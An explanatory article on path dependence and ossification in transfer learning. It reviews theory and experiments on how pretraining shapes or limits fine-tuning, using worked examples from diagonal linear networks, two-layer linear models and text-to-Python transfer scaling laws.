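# Path dependence and ossification in transfer learning: how far fine-tuning can change what pretraining has fixed

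## How pretraining could limit later training

Transfer learning means training a machine-learning model on one body of data and then reusing it as the starting point for a different task. With neural networks, this usually takes two stages. Pretraining, by far the longer stage, uses broad data, which for a language model includes a large share of the public web, along with books and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset, such as medical scans or sample answers to users' questions. The new task then requires much less data, because the network has already learned much of what it needs. But pretraining may fix some of the network's internal features or learning preferences so firmly that fine-tuning cannot undo them, or changes them only at the surface.

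### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A language model, for instance, outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the token that actually follows.

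Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and each step moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The update is θ₁ = θ₀ − ηg, where θ is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, and the steps overshoot if it is too large. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and common optimisers such as Adam also scale the step using running averages of recent gradients.

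Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on different data and far less of it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. That is more than ninety times the amount recommended by the usual rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, about 20 tokens per weight. Pretraining produces the base model, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved along the way. For language models, post-training covers everything after pretraining: fine-tuning on sample answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

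If fine-tuning resets the optimiser's running averages, pretraining can influence it only through the starting weights. How far pretraining limits later training then depends on how much those weights can affect the result.

### Inductive bias, path dependence and ossification

The starting point can matter because large networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one of these solutions rather than another. Suppose a classifier learns to label pictures as "triangle" or "square", and every triangle in the training set is red and every square is blue. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour would both label the training set without errors. The two rules give different labels to a blue triangle, and the training set doesn't show which label is right, so the label the classifier gives depends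 on its inductive bias.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built image sets in which shape and colour were correlated, so that either predicted the label. One hypothesis they raise is that a network is biased towards the features that are easiest to decode from it before training. If that is right, pretraining should shift the bias, because it replaces a randomly initialised network with one that already represents some features far better than others.

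Good performance alone does not show which solution a learner has found. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, despite their poor colour vision, but were using the smell of the paint.

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the details and order of training, beyond the total data and the objective. Some of it is built into gradient descent. Take one step on dataset 1 and then one on dataset 2. The second gradient applies at the place where the first step ended, so it differs a little from the gradient at the start. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, writes the gap between the two possible orders, for small steps, as

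θ(1 then 2) − θ(2 then 1) ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients at the start, and H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians, tables of second derivatives that give how each gradient changes as the weights move.

The order of training can matter even in a network with a single weight w. Suppose w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Task 1 has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and task 2 has the loss ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. One step on task 1 moves the weight to 0.1, and one step on task 2 then moves it to −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. The later task has slightly more effect because its step starts further from its target, where the gradient is larger.

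In this toy case the difference is harmless because the loss has only one valley, so a long run on both tasks together brings either weight back to 0. The loss of a real network has many valleys, and a small early difference can determine which one training ends up in. The survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) therefore separates the path through the weights from other carriers of history, such as the optimiser's averages and the order of the data. An experimenter can reset the averages, but can remove the path's effect only by resetting the weights themselves. The size of that effect in practice is disputed, and was the central question in a 2022 debate on an AI alignment forum.

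Path dependence is neutral in itself, and transfer learning relies on it, since pretraining is meant to shape the final model. Ossification is the harmful case, in which a pretrained and fine-tuned model does worse on the new task than a model trained on it from scratch with a matched budget. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this use of the word.

### Four meanings of "hard to change"

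Researchers who call a pretrained model hard to change may mean different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a network that can no longer lower its training loss, one that learns more slowly, and one that learns the training set perfectly but performs worse on new examples. It helps to sort claims about pretrained models by the measurement that would support them.

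Ossification means that a pretrained model ends up worse than a fresh one, even after both have stopped improving. The test is to train both models on the same new data until neither improves, then compare their losses on examples that neither saw in training. Berariu and colleagues call the difference the generalisation gap. They don't limit the number of updates, so a pretrained model could take ten times as long as a fresh one and still show no gap.

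**Slower learning.** Plasticity is a network's ability to improve on new data within a fixed training budget, and loss of plasticity is the decline of that ability as earlier training goes on. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the plasticity of a checkpoint θ as P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]. Here ℓ(θ*) is the final loss after running the optimiser from θ for a set number of steps on a randomly drawn learning problem, E is the average over many such problems, and b is a baseline, the loss of some trivial predictor. The change in P between the start of training and a later checkpoint is the plasticity gained or lost, and b cancels out of this difference.

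In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge train a copy of each language-model checkpoint on a language absent from its earlier training. They measure how quickly it adapts by the area under the curve of validation loss (loss on held-out text), with a smaller area meaning quicker adaptation. The area also depends on where the curve begins, so a model that starts with a low loss can score well even if it then learns slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that researchers use "plasticity" for both the ability to fit new training data and the ability to generalise from them.

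**Damage to old abilities.** Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. A model prone to it may still learn the new task quickly and well, so "fragile" describes it better than "rigid". The relevant measure is how much damage a given amount of change does. Springer and colleagues measure this in two ways. They either add random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tune at a fixed learning rate, then record how much worse the model becomes at predicting text like its pretraining data.

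Models might differ here partly because of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, a small shift δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, which is at most half the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian times the squared length of δ. The same shift can therefore raise the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. If extra pretraining improves the base model but also makes it more sensitive to weight changes, the added damage from fine-tuning can eventually outweigh the improvement. Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where longer pretraining improves the base model but worsens the fine-tuned model.

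A fine-tuned model can pass every test on its new task and still contain the solution it learned in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call the part that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper", a minimal transformation on top of abilities that remain. Researchers can look for the old solution by searching the network's internals for its mechanism, or by briefly training the model towards its old behaviour and counting the steps until that behaviour returns. If they count steps, they also need to run the same test on a model that never had the ability, because quick relearning proves little if that model learns the behaviour just as quickly.

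Continual-learning researchers describe a stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a network that learns new information easily tends to overwrite what it had already learned. An intervention that fixes slow learning may well make forgetting worse.

### What a fair comparison needs

Ossification and slow learning are both claims about how a pretrained model compares with one trained from scratch, and a careless comparison can falsely suggest either effect or hide it. Both models should train on the same examples of the new task, so that they differ only in pretraining. If the pretrained model still does worse, pretraining harmed it. The amount of new data also matters. When examples are scarce, the model trained from scratch will usually do worse because it has too few to learn from, and the much larger benefit of pretraining hides any harm. The comparison therefore tests clearly for harm only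 when new data are plentiful.

Matching compute between a pretrained network and one trained from scratch is not straightforward. The network trained from scratch may need many more steps, so stopping both runs at the same early step favours the pretrained one. That is a valid test of learning speed, but a test of the end result needs both runs to continue until they level off. The compute used for pretraining should be counted when deciding whether to build a base model, but can be ignored if one is already available.

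The learning rate is probably the easiest thing to get wrong, because a rate that suits random weights may not suit trained ones. Weights often grow during training, and a step of a given size then changes a large weight proportionally less, so the effective rate falls even when the nominal rate is constant. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects loss of plasticity to this fall and proposes raising the rate again. A pretrained model may therefore do badly at an inherited rate only because that rate is wrong for it. Each model needs its own search for a good rate before anyone concludes that its weights have become hard to change.

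The optimiser's running averages can also disrupt later training. Adam divides an average of recent gradients by the square root of an average of their squares. When the task changes abruptly, the loss jumps and the gradients grow, and under the usual settings the numerator grows faster than the denominator. Lyle and colleagues explain how the resulting oversized steps can ruin a network that was otherwise able to learn. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis therefore ask authors who compare fine-tuning runs to report whether they kept or reset these averages.

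Retuning the learning rate for each model is not always the right control. Measuring a model's fragility requires changes of equal size, so Springer and colleagues hold the learning rate fixed in part of their work. A separately tuned rate could be gentler for the more fragile model, which would partly hide its fragility in the results without removing it from the weights.

### Inductive bias or optimisation failure

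If the pretrained model still comes out differently in a fair comparison, there are two explanations, and they lead to opposite predictions about the effect of more data.

One limit is bias, because pretraining makes some solutions easier to reach and fine-tuning ends at one of those. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version of this for diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve on paper. Fine-tuning ends at the solution β that has the lowest penalty Q(β) among those that fit every fine-tuning example. What the network learned in pretraining affects Q but not which solutions fit. In a linear problem with D unknown coefficients, fewer than D independent examples leave infinitely many solutions that fit, and Q determines which one fine-tuning reaches. With D independent, noise-free examples,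 only one solution fits, so Q no longer affects the result.

The classifier of triangles and squares works the same way. Adding correctly labelled blue triangles to the training set rules out classifying by colour alone. A handful may not be enough, since a large network can memorise them and still classify everything else by colour. The counterexamples must be numerous and varied enough to rule out that solution too. Bias determines which solution the network learns only when several fit the new data, but more may fit than a quick look at the dataset suggests.

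The other explanation is optimisation failure, in which a better solution exists and the data favour it, but gradient descent does not reach it from the pretrained weights. Lyle and colleagues distinguish what a network can represent from what it can be trained to represent. Their extreme case is a network whose units have all saturated. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, small changes to its incoming weights do not affect the output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and they do not change. More examples of the same kind also give zero gradients, so data alone will not help, but a different optimiser, a higher learning rate or a partial reset of the weights might. The theorem about Q does not cover this case, because it assumes that training reaches zero error.

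Slow learning is almost by definition an optimisation problem. Surface change looks more like bias, because the fine-tuning examples specify only outputs, and a network can produce those either by changing thoroughly or by adding a small correction to what it already computes. Either cause can make the end result worse, and the training loss helps to tell them apart. If a pretrained model and one trained from scratch fit the new examples equally well and differ only on held-out ones, bias is the more likely cause, and the gap should close as the dataset grows. If the pretrained model fits even the training examples less well, after a proper search for a learning rate, the problem is in the optimisation, and more data won't fix it.

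## Theory: networks simple enough to solve

Nobody can tell from inspecting a large network which solution fine-tuning will reach. For some linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, the training equations can be solved exactly. Two such models are relevant to the difference between bias and optimisation failure. The diagonal linear network of Anguita and colleagues shows how pretraining sets the bias of fine-tuning. In the two-layer network of Springer and colleagues, fine-tuning leaves some features unchanged, and its changes to the others can cancel the benefit of longer pretraining.

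### Lazy and rich training

A linear network can still learn in complicated ways, because each of its coefficients is a product of weights. In the simplest case, a coefficient is β = wv, where w is a hidden-layer weight and v is a readout weight. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so with very small steps, β moves at a speed of w² + v² times the slope of the loss with respect to β. If the starting weights are large, the factor w² + v² hardly changes during training. If they are small, it grows as β grows, so a coefficient that becomes slightly larger than the others soon becomes much larger.

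Researchers call training lazy when these speeds stay nearly constant, because the network's internal features then remain almost fixed and training only recombines them. They call training rich when it reshapes the features. Real networks fall between the two extremes, depending partly on the size of their initial weights.

When several solutions fit the data, the training regime affects which one the network reaches. If a diagonal network's coefficients start at zero, lazy training ends at the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while rich training ends at the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose two features are identical and the network splits a coefficient of 1 equally between them. The sum of squares falls from 1 to ½, but the sum of absolute values stays at 1. Lazy training therefore spreads the coefficients over many features, while rich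 training favours sparse solutions, which use only a few. If the true rule is sparse, rich training can find it from fewer examples.

Unlike a network trained once, a fine-tuned network starts from weights that pretraining has already changed, so it can begin by learning some features far faster than others. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out the resulting bias for networks whose weights are vanishingly small before pretraining, and used simulations to measure how well they generalise. Anguita and colleagues extended the result to initial weights of any size and derived a formula for the error.

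### The penalty that fine-tuning minimises

A diagonal linear network gives every input its own private route to the output. Each route has a positive and a negative pathway, so the coefficient is β = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻. The two pathways start out equal, which puts β at zero. Three numbers describe the initial weights:

- The absolute scale c is w² + v², the overall size of the weights before pretraining.
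- The relative scale λ is (w² − v²)/(w² + v²). It runs from −1, where all the weight is in the readout layer, to 1, where it is all in the hidden layer.
- The readout scale γ is the value to which the experimenter resets every readout weight before fine-tuning.

Pretraining runs until the error is zero. The experimenter then resets the readout weights and sets the hidden weight in both pathways to the sum of their two pretrained values. The network's output is zero again for every input, so only the size of each hidden weight remains from pretraining.

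Fine-tuning then ends at the fitting solution with the lowest penalty Q, which is the sum of one cost q(z) per feature, where z is the feature's coefficient after fine-tuning:

q(z) = (S/4) · [1 − √(1 + x²) + x · arcsinh(x)], with x = 2z/S

S = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²

Here b is the coefficient that the feature had at the end of pretraining, and arcsinh(x) is the logarithm of x + √(1 + x²). This is Theorem 4.1 of Anguita and colleagues, who write √k for S. (Their appendix's own algebra leads to 2γ² where the theorem has γ², but the examples below set γ to 0, where the two agree.)

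When γ is 0, S is the speed at which the coefficient starts to move in fine-tuning, per unit of slope in the loss. While z is small compared with S, the penalty is about z²/(2S), which is quadratic in z and small if S is large. Once z is much larger than S, the penalty is about (z/2)(ln(4z/S) − 1) for positive z, which grows almost in proportion to z. The penalty for using a feature is therefore lower when its coefficient starts to move faster.

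Pretraining enters only through b. If a feature's pretrained coefficient is much larger than c, its S is close to 2(1 + λ)|b|. If pretraining never used the feature, b is 0 and S is 4c(1 + λ). The gap between these two values widens as the initial weights get smaller.

When c = 0.001, λ = 0, γ = 0 and b = 3.16 (roughly the size of an active coefficient in the paper's simulations), the pretrained feature has S = 0.002 × (1 + 3160) ≈ 6.32. A fine-tuning coefficient of 1 then gives x = 0.316 and a penalty of 0.078. For the same coefficient, a new feature has S = 0.004, x = 500 and a penalty of 2.95, about 38 times as large. The next table repeats the calculation for other scales and shows the effect of doubling the pretrained feature's coefficient from 1 to 2.

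| Absolute scale c | Relative scale λ | Cost on pretrained feature | Cost on new feature | Ratio | Doubling multiplies the pretrained cost by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.078 | 2.95 | 38 | 3.91 |
| 0.001 | −0.99 | 1.59 | 5.26 | 3.3 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.123 | 2.1 | 3.95 |

With c = 1, the initial weights are so large that what pretraining added makes little difference, and the old feature loses nearly all of its advantage. A large γ also nearly removes this advantage, because it adds the same amount to every feature's learning speed.

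The relative scale, λ, works differently. When λ is close to −1, the readout layer holds nearly all the weight during pretraining, and the reset then discards most of it. Only small hidden weights remain, so even pretrained features start slowly and training is rich again. Yet λ has no effect on the solution that pretraining reaches, so two base models with different λ can compute exactly the same function and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning data. This path dependence arises without randomness or an unusual data order, and no test of the base model's outputs could reveal it.

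### Why full reuse and full sparsity exclude each other

Ideally, a pretrained network would have a very small penalty on old features and would use only the few that the new task needs. In the table, the setting that most reduces the penalty on old features has a nearly quadratic penalty, so it spreads its coefficients across many features. The setting with λ = −0.99 is closer to a sparse bias, but it reduces the penalty on old features much less.

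Anguita and colleagues show that no choice of scales avoids this, using two measures from Lippl and Lindsey. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which a feature's penalty rises when its fine-tuning coefficient rises by one per cent. It is 1 for a fully sparse bias and 2 for a quadratic one. Pretraining dependence (PD) is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient b rises by one per cent. It is 0 if pretraining makes no difference and −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to b. The ℓ-order always lies between 1 and 2, PD between −1 and 0, and their sum between 1 and 2 (Proposition 5.1).

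The reason is short. The cost is S multiplied by a function of z/S, so raising both z and S by one per cent raises it by one per cent. Since z alone contributes the ℓ-order, S alone must contribute 1 − ℓ-order. And a one per cent rise in b raises S by some fraction e of one per cent, where e is between 0 and 1. So

PD = e · (1 − ℓ-order)

A fully sparse bias has an ℓ-order of 1, so PD is zero for any value of e. PD can reach −1 only if the ℓ-order is 2. In the worked example, a pretrained feature has an ℓ-order of 1.98 and a PD of −0.98 at λ = 0. At λ = −0.99, its ℓ-order is 1.30 and its PD is −0.30.

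The limits and the ground between them give four regimes.

| Regime | ℓ-order | PD | How to reach it | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | 1 | 0 | λ near −1, γ near 0 | A few features, none shared with pretraining |
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | 2 | −1 | c near 0, λ near 1 | The same features as in pretraining |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | 2 | 0 | Very large c or γ | Neither overlap nor sparsity helps |
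| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Below 2 | Below 0 | Small c and γ, λ in between | A small subset of the pretrained features |

Anguita and colleagues judged the suitability of each regime from error curves, which they calculated with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for finding the typical behaviour of very large systems. The method is not rigorous in general, but here its predictions agreed with the results of training diagonal networks with 5,000 inputs.

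The best regime depends on how many of the old task's features the new task needs. If it needs exactly the same features, a strong dependence on pretraining helps, and moving λ towards −1 makes generalisation worse. If it needs only a tenth of them, the same move improves generalisation, because ruling out the other nine tenths now helps more than a strong dependence on pretraining does.

The effect of λ also depends on the amount of pretraining data. When there are too few examples to determine the pretraining task, λ makes little difference, because the network has learned little worth reusing. With more data, λ matters more, most of all for tasks that share no features with pretraining. If pretraining was incomplete, a negative λ can help even when the features overlap fully, because fine-tuning can then correct small errors left by pretraining.

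### One example, then two

The bias disappears once the data determine the answer, as we can see in a network with two features. Suppose pretraining used feature A, with b = 3.16, and never used feature B. The new task depends only on B, so the right coefficients are 0 for A and 1 for B. The scales are the same as in the first worked example.

The first fine-tuning example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1, so any pair of coefficients that sums to 1 fits it. The pair with the lowest penalty is the one where increasing either coefficient slightly would raise the penalty at the same rate. That rate is ½ arcsinh(2z/S), so the coefficients must be proportional to the two values of S. Feature A gets 6.322/6.326, or 0.9994, and feature B gets 0.0006, so the network fits its data perfectly but relies almost entirely on the wrong feature.

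A network trained from scratch has the same S for both features, so it would give each a coefficient of 0.5. Its squared error in the coefficients is 0.5, against almost 2 for the pretrained network, so pretraining increases the error when there is only one example. If the new task had depended on A instead, the pretrained network would have been almost exactly right, while the network trained from scratch would still have had an error of 0.5.

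If we add a second example with inputs 1 and −1 and a target of −1, the coefficients must sum to 1 and differ by −1, so they must be 0 and 1. Both networks learn these values. The penalty still ranks every pair of coefficients as before, but only one pair fits both examples. In a diagonal network trained to zero error on clean data, any harm from pretraining therefore comes from a shortage of data.

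At c = 1, the single-example split would have been 68 to 32 instead of 99.94 to 0.06, so larger initial weights reduce the error but don't remove it. The relative scale doesn't affect this split because it multiplies both values of S equally. It does matter when the examples point to one feature more strongly than the other.

### Checks in deeper networks

Anguita and colleagues tested whether the three scales have similar effects in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the remaining two. They repeated this with many random choices of classes. To imitate a negative relative scale, they scaled down the initial weights of the first layer and the first three of the network's four stages.

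Networks with smaller initial weights in their early layers generalised better after fine-tuning, while larger initial weights throughout the network made generalisation worse. Scaling down the final layer's weights after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of fine-tuning examples. The ranking of individual scaling factors was not always consistent, but the inconsistent differences were not statistically significant. The advantage of smaller early-layer weights held with the Adam optimiser, with a 60/40 division of the classes, and with fine-tuning on two classes of SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

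The researchers also looked for signs of the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. In that regime, fine-tuning should narrow the set of directions along which the network's activations vary, and nearly all the remaining directions should have been already present after pretraining. They found this pattern in the final ResNet layer. It also appeared with a simpler method from Lippl and Lindsey, which shrinks all the weights by a constant factor before fine-tuning. This method is practical because it works on a base model that someone else has already trained.

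A second test used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single hidden layer. It was pretrained on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by the modulus. Fine-tuning then used nine moduli, including three new ones that share prime factors with the old (55, 87 and 97) and three that share none (49, 127 and 169). Smaller initial weights in the embedding, the layer that turns each number into a vector, generally gave lower validation error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder. This fits the idea that the network reuses features tied to particular primes, but pretraining may just have helped less on those moduli, without interfering with learning them.

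These experiments support the claim that weight scales change how well a network fine-tunes. They are weaker evidence for the theory's more specific claim, that the best scale depends on overlap and sparsity, because the image experiments controlled neither quantity directly. SVHN is less like CIFAR-100 than the held-out CIFAR classes are, but nobody knows how large that difference is in terms of overlap and sparsity.

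### Features learned one at a time

The diagonal network can't be used to study damage to old abilities, because the experimenter resets its output to zero before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues use a model that still computes its pretrained function when fine-tuning begins. Their network multiplies its input by two square matrices, first W₂ and then W₁, and pretraining fits the product to a target matrix.

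Any square matrix can be split into separate channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Mathematicians call these strengths singular values, and Springer and colleagues call them features. Fine-tuning has its own target matrix, with the same channels but different strengths.

A channel whose current strength is a and whose pretraining target is p grows at a rate of 4a(p − a) when the two layers share the strength equally. Growth is slow while a is tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches p. Starting from 0.000001, a channel with a target of 3 reaches half its target after 1.24 units of time, while one with a target of 1 takes 3.45. If the starting weights are small enough, the network learns its channels almost one at a time, beginning with those that have the largest targets. Stopping pretraining early therefore leaves the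 channels with small targets close to zero.

In fine-tuning, the same rule applies with a new target f, so the rate is 4a(f − a). If a is exactly zero, the rate is zero, and the network never learns the feature, however much the new task depends on it. Saturated units cause the same kind of optimisation failure.

Exact zeros occur only in the idealised version, though. In the real model, an unlearned feature is tiny and will eventually grow. With a fine-tuning target of 3, it takes 1.24 units of time to reach half that value from a start of 0.000001, and 2.39 from a start a million times smaller. The model therefore produces only a modest delay, which grows logarithmically as the starting value shrinks. The formal theorems rule out this growth by assuming starting weights so small that the unlearned features have no time to grow within the planned number of fine-tuning steps.

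### When one more feature does harm

Suppose pretraining has learned the first n features and fine-tuning then runs until each of these reaches its new target. The unlearned ones stay at zero. The loss on the pretraining task is now the sum of (f − p)² over the learned features and p² over the unlearned ones. Learning one more feature before fine-tuning therefore changes the final pretraining loss by

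(f − p)² − p² = f(f − 2p)

This is positive exactly when f is more than twice p. Take a feature with p = 1. Learning it always lowers the base model's loss by 1. If f = 1.5, learning it also lowers the loss after fine-tuning, by 0.75. If f = 2, it leaves that loss unchanged. If f = 3, it raises that loss by 3, because fine-tuning moves the feature so far past its old value that the network would do better on the pretraining task without it.

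Suppose a network with three features is pretrained on targets 3, 2 and 1, then fine-tuned on targets 4, 3.5 and 3.

| Features learned in pretraining | Pretraining loss of base model | Pretraining loss after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 | 0 |

The base model improves with every feature. After fine-tuning, its loss on the old task first falls and then rises, a small example of catastrophic overtraining. The damage from fine-tuning, which is the difference between the second and third columns, grows from 1 to 3.25 to 7.25. Springer and colleagues call this growth progressive sensitivity. In the idealised model it needs no threshold, because every extra feature whose target differs between the two tasks adds (f − p)² to the damage. Overtraining occurs only when this extra damage exceeds the gain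 of p², which is where the factor of two comes from.

The formal version of the theorem allows for finite batches and starting weights that are not quite zero, and it assumes a factor of more than four. That threshold is sufficient for the proof but does not mark where the harm begins.

The last column shows that performance on the new task improves with every feature learned, until the fit is perfect. In this model, longer pretraining never makes the network worse at what fine-tuning teaches it. The theorem is about forgetting, and it does not support the idea that long pretraining leaves a model unable to learn. Springer and colleagues report that some of their language models also got worse at the fine-tuning task itself, which this theory does not explain.

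Random noise in the weights gives a similar threshold, even without a second task. Consider a network with d inputs and d outputs, with independent noise of variance s² added to every weight. The noise in one layer reaches the output through the weights of the other, so each learned feature of strength p adds 2ds²p to the expected loss. Learning the feature also removes p² from the loss, so it raises the expected loss overall if p is less than 2ds². With three inputs and outputs and a noise variance of 0.25, this threshold is 1.5. Learning a feature of strength 3 or 2 lowers the expected loss, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 0.5. Weak features are learned late, so further pretraining eventually increases sensitivity to noise more than it improves accuracy.

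### Holding the weights back

An obvious remedy is to keep fine-tuning close to its starting point. Springer and colleagues add a penalty of μ times the squared distance between the current matrix and the pretrained one. Each learned feature then stops at a compromise, (f + μp)/(1 + μ), so its distance from the old value shrinks from f − p to (f − p)/(1 + μ). Repeating the earlier comparison, an extra feature does harm only if

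f > (2 + μ)p

A stronger penalty raises the threshold and so delays the onset of overtraining, as Theorem 4.7 states. (The formal statement in the appendix has this inequality the other way round, which must be a slip, because the algebra supports the main text.)

In the three-feature example, the hardest case is f = 3 with p = 1. At μ = 1 the threshold is exactly 3, and learning the last feature does not change the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. At μ = 2 the overtraining is gone, and the pretraining loss after fine-tuning falls from 5.11 to 1.36 to 0.81 as pretraining goes on. But the fully pretrained network, which would have fitted the new task perfectly without the penalty, now has a loss of 3.22 on that task. A penalty strong enough to protect the old task always raises the loss on the new one, because the two tasks require different values of the same number.

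That conflict is partly a product of the model, in which each channel has a single strength that applies to both tasks. A larger network could in principle respond differently to the two kinds of input and keep both abilities, roughly as a "wrapper" around old abilities would.

### What the solvable models leave out

Neither network can build a new feature, so fine-tuning can only strengthen or weaken existing ones. In the diagonal network, the features are the inputs themselves. The analysis of the two-layer network assumes that the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks share all their channels. Anguita and colleagues argue that their model is relevant to ReLU networks because training changes both the direction and the size of a ReLU unit's weights, and the changes in size follow the same equations as a diagonal network. Their model leaves out the changes in direction, which are how a unit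 comes to respond to something it did not respond to before.

Fine-tuning also starts differently in this theory than in ordinary practice. Companies that fine-tune a language model don't usually reset its readout weights, and they don't return its outputs to zero. Anguita and colleagues equalise the two pathways because their network would otherwise be biased towards coefficients with the same sign as in pretraining. In practice, that bias would make the effect of pretraining larger than their formula predicts, at least for a task that reverses a relationship learned in pretraining.

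Springer and colleagues have to assume how the two sets of targets are related. Overtraining follows if the new task needs the weak, late-learned features at more than twice their old strength. The theory doesn't establish that instruction data or medical text meets this condition. The U-shaped curves they found in language models are compatible with this explanation, but also with others in which sensitivity rises for a different reason.

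Both analyses use squared error and noiseless labels. They omit the changing learning rates and optimiser averages of real training, and their linear units cannot saturate, so they leave out several known ways a network can stop learning. The order of examples within a stage also has no effect, although other researchers have used linear networks to study critical periods, in which early training leaves lasting effects.

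The most useful next step would be to measure the theory's quantities in a model that people use. Clémentine Dominé, who helped develop the diagonal-network theory, lists two open questions in the slides of a 2026 talk on it: whether the ℓ-order and pretraining dependence of a large network can be measured, and whether the two still trade off there. Until someone measures them, a developer can try smaller early layers or a shrunken readout and see whether fine-tuning improves, but cannot tell in advance which regime a base model is in.

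## Pretrained models against models trained from scratch

In the diagonal linear network, pretraining does no harm once the new data determine the answer. Comparisons with training from scratch test whether real networks behave the same way. With little data, the pretrained network nearly always performs better. Its advantage often shrinks as the data grow, and in a few experiments it has performed worse than the network trained from scratch. It is still unclear how much of that shortfall comes from pretraining itself and how much from poorly tuned experiments.

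### From text to Python

Hernandez and colleagues, who named ossification in a 2021 study, trained transformers on up to 22 billion characters of Python from GitHub. Some models started from random weights, while others had already trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Model size and dataset size each varied over four orders of magnitude, and every run continued until the loss stopped improving.

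They measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data are scarce, it follows a power law:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

Here N is the number of weights, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

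For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is about 774 and (D_F)^α is about 9.7, so D_T is about 142 million characters, some 470 times the size of the fine-tuning dataset. The paper's own illustration of this case is labeled about 1,000 times, so the law probably describes the general trend better than any single point.

With these exponents, ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the multiplier in this example falls from 470 to 72. Ten times as many weights multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same effect as a hundred times as much fine-tuning data. Pretraining on the mix of text and code gives k = 210,000, α = 0.096 and the same β, so D_T in the same example is about 545 million characters.

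Ordinary web text contains some Python, which could have explained the apparent transfer. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text, about the amount the text would already have needed to contain to explain the larger models' performance before fine-tuning. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the addition would have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit must have come from the text itself.

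### The reversal in small models

The power law applies only when the fine-tuning data are at most a tenth of D(N), the amount that brings a model of size N within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, the result reversed, and the smallest models, which had around a million weights, did better when trained from scratch. The pretrained ones did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). In this range D_T is negative, as if pretraining had removed Python from the training set. The power law can't produce a negative D_T because its k is positive.

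This is hard to explain by inductive bias alone, because the effect of a bias like the one in the diagonal network should fade as data accumulate. A model with a million weights also can't memorise hundreds of millions of characters, so its loss on held-out code should be close to its training loss. The runs from scratch found better settings of the weights that training from the pretrained weights did not reach, which looks like optimisation failure.

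A badly chosen learning rate is the simplest failure of this kind, and Hernandez and colleagues did not rule it out. They took the learning rate and other training settings from earlier work on training language models from scratch. They tried a few other learning rates for fine-tuning, but only on larger models with small datasets, whereas the reversal appeared in small models with large datasets. They acknowledge that more tuning might have removed the pretrained models' disadvantage and that large models might behave differently. They also suspect that tuning matters more when data are abundant.

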